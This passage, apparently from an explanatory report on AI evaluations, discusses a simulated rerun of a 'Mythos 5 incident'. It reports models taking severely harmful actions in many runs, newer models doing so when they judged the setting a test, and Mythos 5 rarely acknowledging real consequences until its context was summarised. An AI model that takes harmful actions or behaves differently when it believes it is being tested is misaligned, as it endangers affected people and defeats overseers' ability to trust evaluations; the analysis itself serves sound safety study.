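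Recognising a test can also make a well-meaning model look worse. The investigators built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. We should worry about a model that is quick to decide this, because one day it may be wrong.

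### Which agent is under test?

Asking about an agent's motive assumes that the agent has fairly stable aims. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) found that language models can drift away from their usual helpful character during a conversation, and that this was more common when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model about its own nature than in coding work. A motive that investigators find in one conversation may therefore be missing from the next.

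Mythos 5's answers changed within a single run. Its working memory could hold only part of the run's long record, so the system twice replaced earlier material with a summary. Before the second summary, the model almost never acknowledged that its actions might have real effects. Immediately afterwards, it did so in about 40 per cent of answers. Neither the internet nor the model's training had changed in between. How often it acknowledged the risk depended partly on how much of its own past conduct was in its working memory.
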